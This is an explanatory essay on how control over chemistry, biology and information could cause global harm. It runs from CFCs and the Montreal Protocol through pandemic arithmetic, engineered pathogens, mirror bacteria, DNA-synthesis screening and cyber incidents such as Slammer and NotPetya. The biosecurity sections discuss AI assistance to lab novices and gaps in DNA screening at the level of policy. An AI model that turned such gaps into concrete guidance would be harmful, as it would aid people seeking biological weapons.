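CFCs began as a safety measure. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks could kill people in their homes. In 1928 a team under Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, proposed CFCs instead. In 1930 Midgley inhaled one and blew out a candle with it, showing that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. According to the Open University, CFCs were used for more than forty years without apparent trouble before anyone discovered the danger. They hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

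In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs rise intact until, above about 20 kilometres, ultraviolet light is energetic enough to split off their chlorine. CFCs do not dissolve in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere cannot break them down. The chemists calculated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. At the time the air held only about five years' worth of production, so they expected the concentration to rise to between 10 and 30 times its 1974 level even if output stopped growing. By the same arithmetic, with a lifetime of 50 years, emissions would have had to fall by 90% just to stop the concentration from rising.

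The free chlorine destroys ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It does so in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then pulls away the one the chlorine took, freeing the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. Chlorine is a catalyst, meaning it speeds up the reaction without being used up. The cycle pauses when the chlorine reacts with something else, such as methane, and ends when the product of that reaction drifts down and rain removes it. By then, one chlorine atom has destroyed many thousands of ozone molecules.

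The warning led the United States and a few other countries to ban CFCs in most spray cans by the late 1970s, but CFC production was rising again by 1980 as manufacturers used more of the chemicals in refrigeration and foam. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s.

Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, where the damage first became severe. Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning was right about the danger, but they had calculated only reactions between gases and had written that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds traps air that gets cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, inactive chlorine compounds turn into forms that attack ozone as soon as the sun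 returns, through a cycle slightly different from the one above. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, on 16 September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that firmly linked the hole to chlorine.

### The ozone layer without the treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which ozone-depleting chemicals were never regulated. They assumed that production grew by 3% a year from 1974, a cautious assumption given that CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year until then. Even 3% growth multiplies production nearly fifteenfold over 91 years. Their model calculated chemistry, winds and temperature together, so ozone loss could change conditions in the stratosphere and cause further loss.

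By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Shortly before 2040, the global average fell below the level that scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole. At noon on a clear July day at Washington's latitude, fair skin that burned in about 15 minutes in 1980 would burn in about 5 by 2065. DNA-damaging ultraviolet light would increase by about 650%.

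In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics declined slowly until the early 2050s, then dropped to almost nothing by 2058. Stronger upward winds had cooled the air there until ozone-destroying reactions like those over Antarctica began on airborne particles. With less ozone, the air absorbed less heat from sunlight and cooled further. A simpler model with different chemistry and winds produced the same collapse. Local ozone levels in 2050 would have given little warning of it.

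Newman and colleagues acknowledge some limits of the simulation. They fixed sea temperatures in advance, so the extra CFCs could not warm the oceans, although CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. They also left out chemistry in the lower atmosphere, and faster winds in the stratosphere would have destroyed CFCs somewhat sooner. A bigger objection is that people would have been very unlikely to keep releasing CFCs until 2065 as their crops failed and their skin burned. The 67% is better read as the harm possible if the world never reacted than as a forecast of what would have happened without this particular treaty. Serious harm would still have followed a late reaction, because most of the CFCs already in the air would have stayed there for decades.

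The simulation also complicates Nielsen's view that CFCs were a serious threat but not a threat to civilization. That view fairly describes the damage CFCs did, but governments had limited that damage.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did. It succeeded partly because the industry was small and concentrated. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and production required large chemical plants. Governments could therefore control output at the factory without inspecting every refrigerator.

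Substitutes were also within reach, but companies did not develop them on their own. DuPont started looking for alternatives in the 1970s, then largely stopped around 1980 because they would cost more and nobody had to buy them. It resumed the work in 1986, when the renewed prospect of regulation created a market for products that industry had described as unavailable. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that switching would cost the country about $21 billion and bring over a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, even if the United States acted alone.

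Members of the Montreal Protocol could not sell CFCs to non-members or buy CFCs from them, and the import ban also covered products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Manufacturers therefore had little to gain by moving to a country outside the treaty. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund that paid their additional costs. China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed to set up the fund. It has since approved more than $4 billion in projects, and every country has ratified the Protocol.

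The original Montreal Protocol was too weak to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. It required a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century, but emissions in 1987 were several times what natural processes removed. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews, which governments used to tighten the limits to a complete phase-out. In 2016, they extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. WMO, the United Nations weather agency, says that 164 parties have ratified this change, known as the Kigali Amendment, and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

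Atmospheric monitoring revealed the most serious known violation of the CFC ban. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as before. Annual emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes higher than before, although countries were reporting almost no production. Stations in South Korea and Japan later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where environmental investigators found foam factories using the banned gas. China cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level. Scientists could not locate the rest of the increase because many regions had no suitable stations nearby.

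That sort of check is becoming harder. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. Long records matter because weather can hide the trend. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In 2026, unusually strong polar winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) quotes Newman's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

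In their 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. One threat to that timetable is the Protocol's exemption for *feedstocks*, chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The exemption was based on the assumption that very little would escape, but the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that emissions of some feedstocks have been larger than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock leaks and debris from spacecraft could delay recovery by up to a decade.

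### Why carbon dioxide is harder to control

The air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before the industrial revolution. The concentration averaged about 424 parts per million in 2024 and has risen further since. It rose by about 3.5 parts per million between 2023 and 2024, the largest one-year increase since continuous measurements began in the 1950s. Emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.

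The bath formula works poorly for carbon dioxide because the gas has no single lifetime. Sunlight destroys CFCs, but carbon dioxide mostly moves between the air, plants and the sea. Land and oceans take up about half of each year's emissions, while a sizeable part of the rest stays in the air for thousands of years. Its warming effect therefore depends mainly on the total that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. With deforestation, the world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, which gives

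0.45°C × 42 / 1,000 ≈ 0.02°C a year,

or about 0.2°C a decade. With constant emissions, the amount of a CFC in the air eventually levels off, but carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet until net emissions are close to zero.

Few of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol apply to fossil fuels. They still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and the emitters include nearly every driver, farm and power company. There are far fewer producers. The Carbon Majors database links 80% of fossil-fuel and cement emissions between 2016 and 2022 to 57 companies and states. In principle, governments could limit extraction by these producers, as they limited CFC production, but many are state-owned and fund public budgets.

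Cost was the other obstacle. For most of the history of climate negotiations, replacing coal and oil would have been expensive, and most of the benefit of one country's cuts went to other countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no trade penalty for leaving, which the United States did for the second time in January 2026. The price of solar power has fallen by about 90% since 2010, and the European Union has begun to apply a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods. These changes make the problem look a little more like the one the Montreal Protocol addressed, though jet fuel and cement still have no cheap substitutes.

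### Lead and other persistent poisons

Lead in petrol harmed people in nearly every country, mostly near the traffic that emitted it. Midgley also developed this additive, which went on sale in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Nielsen counts it among inventions meant to help humanity, but unlike with CFCs, there was an early warning, because several workers who made it died of lead poisoning in 1924. Lead falls out of the air within days or weeks, then stays in soil and dust because it is an element and cannot break down. It damages children's brains and raises the risk of heart disease in adults. Because the harm was mostly local, a country that banned leaded petrol got most of the benefit and did not need to wait for a treaty. Even so, Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the phase-out prevents 1.2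 million early deaths a year.

Some newer chemicals persist in the environment and travel long distances. PFAS, a family of thousands of compounds used in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam, contain carbon-fluorine bonds that hardly anything in nature breaks. Scientists have found them in rain in Tibet and snow in Antarctica. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty in force since 2004, bans or restricts persistent pollutants, including DDT and a few PFAS. It mostly lists chemicals one at a time or in small groups, so manufacturers have been able to replace a banned compound with a similar one that regulators have not yet assessed.

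### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are very deadly at short range, but like any other poison, they become diluted as they spread. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, around 1% of the military dead. According to Nielsen, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to make enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill hundreds of millions of people. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 and injured thousands. Counting the lethal doses in a stockpile greatly exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that every dose reaches a different person.

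The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans producing, possessing or using chemical weapons. Its 193 members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them under international inspection. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, since many of the weapons' ingredients have civilian uses. The United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed to more than 72,000 tonnes.

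The use of chemical weapons continued despite the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had since used sarin and chlorine. The convention cannot ban chlorine outright, because cities need it to purify water. In 2018 Russian operatives used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, according to the British government. Inspectors have also confirmed tear gas, which the convention bans as a weapon of war, in samples that Ukraine collected at the front.

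Inspectors can verify that a government has destroyed what it declared much more easily than they can find what it hid. For chemical weapons, this weakness leads to deaths but does not endanger the planet, because a few hidden tonnes can devastate a neighbourhood but cannot spread much further.

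## How control over biology can harm the whole planet

A germ makes more of itself in every person it infects, unlike a poison, which thins out as it spreads, so the harm a germ does depends very little on how much of it there was at the start. Sender and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the coronavirus particles in everyone infected at one time during the COVID-19 pandemic weighed between 100 grams and 10 kilograms in total. By comparison, nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a single bomb.

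### How an outbreak grows

The *reproduction number*, *R*, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it stays below. Its speed also depends on the generation time, *T*, which is the average gap between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Over *t* days cases multiply by *R*^(*t*/*T*), so

doubling time = *T* × ln 2 / ln *R*.

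With *R* = 2 and *T* = 3 days, cases double every 3 days. To get from 100 cases to one million they have to multiply by 10,000, which takes about 13.3 doublings:

13.3 × 3 days ≈ 40 days.

On day 20, halfway through, there are only about 10,000 cases. A government that waits for 100,000 cases before acting has ten days left before cases reach a million.

An epidemic with the same reproduction number can spread much more slowly if people take longer to infect others. People with HIV often pass it on months or years after catching it, so the HIV epidemic took decades to kill more than 40 million people.

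No outbreak can double forever, because it runs out of people to infect. Let *z* be the share of the population infected by the end. If everybody mixes evenly and nobody is immune at the start, each person receives *Rz* infectious contacts on average over the whole outbreak. The chance of escaping all of them is e^(−*Rz*), and the people who escape make up the share 1 − *z*. This gives the final-size equation:

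1 − *z* = e^(−*Rz*).

For *R* = 2 the solution is about 0.80, since e^(−1.6) is about 0.20. So without countermeasures, four people in five catch the disease.

| Reproduction number | Share immune when new cases start to fall | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

When *R* is 2, cases start to fall once half the population is immune, because each infected person then infects only one other. By that point so many people are infectious that the outbreak still reaches another 30% of the population before it ends. If people cut their contacts by 40%, *R* falls from 2 to 1.2 and the share of the population eventually infected falls from 80% to 31%. If they cut their contacts by a little more than half, the outbreak dies out.

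Real outbreaks usually infect fewer people than the equation predicts, because some people have far more contacts than others and most become more careful when their neighbours fall ill. The equation also assumes that immunity lasts, which was not true for COVID-19.

### Air travel and vaccines

An infected traveller can reach almost any large city within about a day, often before feeling ill. Even strict border closures may delay an outbreak only briefly. If cases abroad double every 3 days, a country that stops 90% of infected arrivals gains about 10 days, because by then the outbreak abroad is ten times larger and as many infected people get in as before. Stopping 99% gains about 20 days. New Zealand did much better in 2020 because it quarantined nearly every arrival and eliminated the cases that got in, which is easier for a remote island country.

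Vaccines take much longer to develop than a fast outbreak would take to spread around the world. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. On 2 December, almost eleven months after the genome was published, Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials. Most of that time went into trials and manufacturing. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every 3 days would have spread through the world's population in three or four months.

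Vaccines also had to be distributed, and at the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. The G7 governments have backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Infections that double every three days would still double 33 times in that period, so people would have to hold down the reproduction number by other means until the vaccine arrived.

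### Two measured pandemics

The 1918 influenza had a reproduction number of around 2 and infected perhaps a third of the world's people. It crossed the oceans by ship, and most of its victims died in the autumn of 1918. It killed about 50 million people, nearly 3% of the world's population, though estimates range from 17 million to 100 million.

The death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic depended heavily on the response, as two neighbouring groups of islands show. New Zealand's administration in Western Samoa let an infected ship dock in November 1918, and about a fifth of the population died. American Samoa kept ships out and recorded no deaths from the pandemic.

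COVID-19 started with a reproduction number of 2.5 to 3 and a generation time of roughly five days, so by the formula, cases should have doubled every three to four days. Confirmed cases worldwide took about ten weeks to rise from 100 to one million, reaching the million on 2 April 2020. That is slower than the formula predicts, partly because China's lockdown held back the first outbreak and partly because testing missed most infections. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years, or about 0.2% of humanity.

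A disease that infected a third of humanity, as the 1918 influenza did, would have to kill 45% of those infected to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's people. If it infected 80%, it would have to kill 19% of them. Some natural diseases are that deadly and others spread that well, but no recorded respiratory pandemic has combined the two.

### How much engineering raises the stakes

One reason to worry about engineered pathogens is that natural selection favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill, whereas someone who wanted to do harm could look for germs that both spread and kill. They could also choose a germ to which few people are immune.

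Sceptics reply that the traits of a germ are hard to change separately. A change that makes a virus deadlier may make it spread less well, and a designer can't find out how the virus would behave in millions of people without releasing it. Far more variants also arise in nature than in any laboratory.

People may already have caused one pandemic by accident. The influenza that spread around the world in 1977 killed an estimated 700,000 people. It was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, although flu viruses normally change a great deal in that time. Many researchers think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

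Reading and writing DNA have become much cheaper. The first human genome cost roughly $3 billion to read, and a laboratory can now read one for a few hundred dollars. The price of making DNA to order has fallen from around $10 a letter in 2000 to less than 10 cents. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

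Laboratory skill has not become easier to acquire at the same rate. Much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to recognise by eye that a culture is unhealthy. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had both money and trained scientists. It tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

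Experts disagree widely about the odds. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median for *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events, was 0.8%. They earned that record on questions that resolve within a year or two, so it is weak evidence of their accuracy over 80 years. But a tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so even a 0.8% chance implies at least 6.5 million deaths on average.

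### Whether AI can stand in for laboratory skill

AI models can answer hard questions about biology, which has raised the concern that they could make up for some of the training a novice lacks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the second could use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

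For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in for the virus. They got safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three of the tasks at the core of the work, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

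With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had designed it expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be harder than the tasks it tested. The AI models it used are now well over a year old, so the trial is stronger evidence that laboratory skill was a barrier in 2025 than that it is one now.

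The results were different when novices solved biology problems on a computer. In another study from early 2026, by researchers at Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible, because knowing the right answer does not give someone the manual skill that lab work requires.

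### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would have all of these molecules reversed. None exists, but Glickstein thinks scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, 2026).

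Mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, might evade other organisms' defences. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and the enzymes that break invaders down have to fit those shapes. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria also could not multiply in mirror ones. If a mirror bacterium could feed itself outdoors, it might infect people, animals and crops on every continent, and nobody could remove it from the environment.

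In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had a professional interest in building such cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards one and stopped. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes another, the synthetic biologist John Glass, as saying that nearly everyone agrees that creating mirror life is "a very, very bad idea".

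Critics replied that mirror bacteria are too far off to justify restrictions, and that they might starve because most food in nature has the wrong handedness. The scientists who gave the warning answered that some nutrients have no handedness. Neither side can settle the dispute by experiment without making the organism.

The critics' stronger worry is that restrictions could hold back useful research. Mirror-image drugs could last longer in the body because enzymes don't break them down, and some work towards better drugs would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. The 2024 warning did not include a call to stop making mirror molecules, but a regulator would have to decide at what point that work becomes dangerous. Not making a whole mirror bacterium would do little harm for now, since no company or patient depends on one.

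The warning has had some effect. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss it, and a UNESCO bioethics committee called for a moratorium. In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for mirror-life research, but no government had made the research illegal, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Some of the scientists are still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026).

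Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that existing oversight, which is based on particular genetic sequences and organisms, works poorly for cells that people build from scratch, and that regulators should look instead at what a system can do.

### From Asilomar to the 2026 research rules

Biologists had restrained themselves once before, in 1974, when a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody knew whether the results might be dangerous. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into guidelines in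 1976, then relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

Asilomar, often cited as a model, took place under unusually favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those depended on public money. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The resulting guidelines still apply mainly as a condition of public funding, so a private company that takes none can generally ignore them.

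The argument returned in 2011, when two teams made a dangerous bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Supporters said such *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new abilities, could show which natural viruses to watch. Opponents said a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent. The United States paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and resumed it under a review system in 2017.

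The July 2026 policy is much stricter. It ends federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible unless it involves an "entity of concern". The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agents.

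According to 虎嗅网, the policy covers seven types of experiment on any pathogen, replaces the funding agencies' review with one by an independent committee, and can bar violators from federal life-science funding for five years. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said it could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it would discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government halted in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy won't cover privately funded research unless Congress passes a law.

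### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 member countries (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) but no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian. In 1979 a leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. The agent did not pass from person to person, so the outbreak stayed local. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

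Inspecting for biological weapons is harder than inspecting for nuclear ones. An inspector can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, but someone can regrow a culture from a tiny sample, so measuring quantities proves little. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Those are real difficulties, but regular visits might have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide.

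A working group has been trying to strengthen the convention before a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. Countries had made progress on a body to review new science, but still disagreed about when a government may refuse to export biological materials and equipment. When the group's final session opened in December, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told members that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

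### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are the closest thing biology has to a control point. Screening software compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms, and staff check the customer if an order matches. According to Epstein and colleagues, private firms developed such software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal life-science funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with this funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must run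 only jobs that an approved screener has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and an institution that violates it can lose its funding for up to five years.

The largest gap in the US rules on synthetic DNA is that they do not cover private buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes scientists who pointed to other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders too short to require screening, and Gronvall about DNA printers already in use and ways to alter organisms without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the shift from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge would get enough money.

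Laws that require screening could close part of the gap. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such a rule could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want access to the American market.

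Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. That would still leave up to a fifth that don't, and a buyer seeking something dangerous needs only one of them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa therefore also want to keep it unclear which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

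These controls would not stop a natural pandemic and could fail to stop an engineered one, so countries also need to share warnings and vaccines quickly. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. It cannot take effect yet because governments have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that come from them.

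The annex is a bargain between countries that find new germs and countries that make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending flu samples to WHO because companies could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Under the annex, countries would share samples and genetic data rapidly in return for fair access to vaccines, tests and treatments.

In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing which germs the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex should cover and what countries must do when they detect one (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly (WHO, *Member States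 reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries would then have to ratify the agreement, and the United States, which left WHO in January 2026, is not expected to join.

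## How control over information can harm the whole planet

An infected computer can send a harmful program to another continent in under a second, while a person infected with a virus usually takes days to pass it on. Copying the program costs almost nothing, and millions of the machines that receive it may run identical code. One bad program can therefore stop hospitals, ports and airlines in dozens of countries on the same day. Computer failures of this kind have been expensive but short. Information can do more lasting harm indirectly, because better calculation and design give people more control over energy, chemistry and biology.

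### Why computers fail together

Suppose that ten hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their computers on any given day. If their systems have nothing in common, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

so it would almost certainly never happen. If all ten depend on one program, and only that program ever fails, the chance is 1%. Either way, each hospital loses its computers about once every hundred days. With shared software, though, they all lose them together, and no neighbouring hospital can take the patients. Engineers call this *common-mode failure*. Sharing software can still make sense for each hospital, since a large supplier can afford to find and fix more faults than a small one.

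The Slammer worm of January 2003 showed how fast a shared fault can spread. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and at 376 bytes it was about as long as a short paragraph of text. It fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected machine could fire off copies to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, estimated that each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second in the early phase. The internet had room for about 4.3 billion addresses, and at least 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines. An infected machine therefore found a new victim about every

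4.3 billion / (75,000 × 4,000 per second) ≈ 14 seconds.

Multiplying by ln 2 gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The same team's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) gives a measured time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 65,000 in a little over two minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm had clogged the networks, but within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines.

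Many network operators began blocking the Slammer worm within an hour, which is quick for a human response but was far too late to limit the infection. The worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights, broke part of Bank of America's cash machine network and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Moore and colleagues thought that a malicious version, or one aimed at more popular software, would have been far worse.

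In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, hackers broke into the company behind a popular Ukrainian accounting program and hid destructive code in its updates. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. NotPetya spread through company networks using stolen passwords and a leaked tool that the US National Security Agency had developed. It brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It also reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Maersk recovered a crucial part of its network directory only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana before the attack reached it. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

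In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company, sent a faulty update for its security software to customers' Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

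### Why none of these came close to devastation

Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation requires a yearly loss of half the world's output, or about $40 trillion at 2017 levels. NotPetya caused a one-time loss of about a four-thousandth of that amount. None of the three incidents is known to have killed large numbers of people.

The damage from these cyber incidents was reversible mainly because the computers survived. A technician can wipe a computer and reinstall its software from a clean copy. Software is easy to copy, which helps a worm spread but also makes repair easier. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, and CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its customers' machines were working again within ten days of the faulty update. Ports and airlines could also do part of their work with paper and telephones, and computers with different software kept running. *The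 Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that many experts consider the effects of cyberattacks so far to have been small and reversible.

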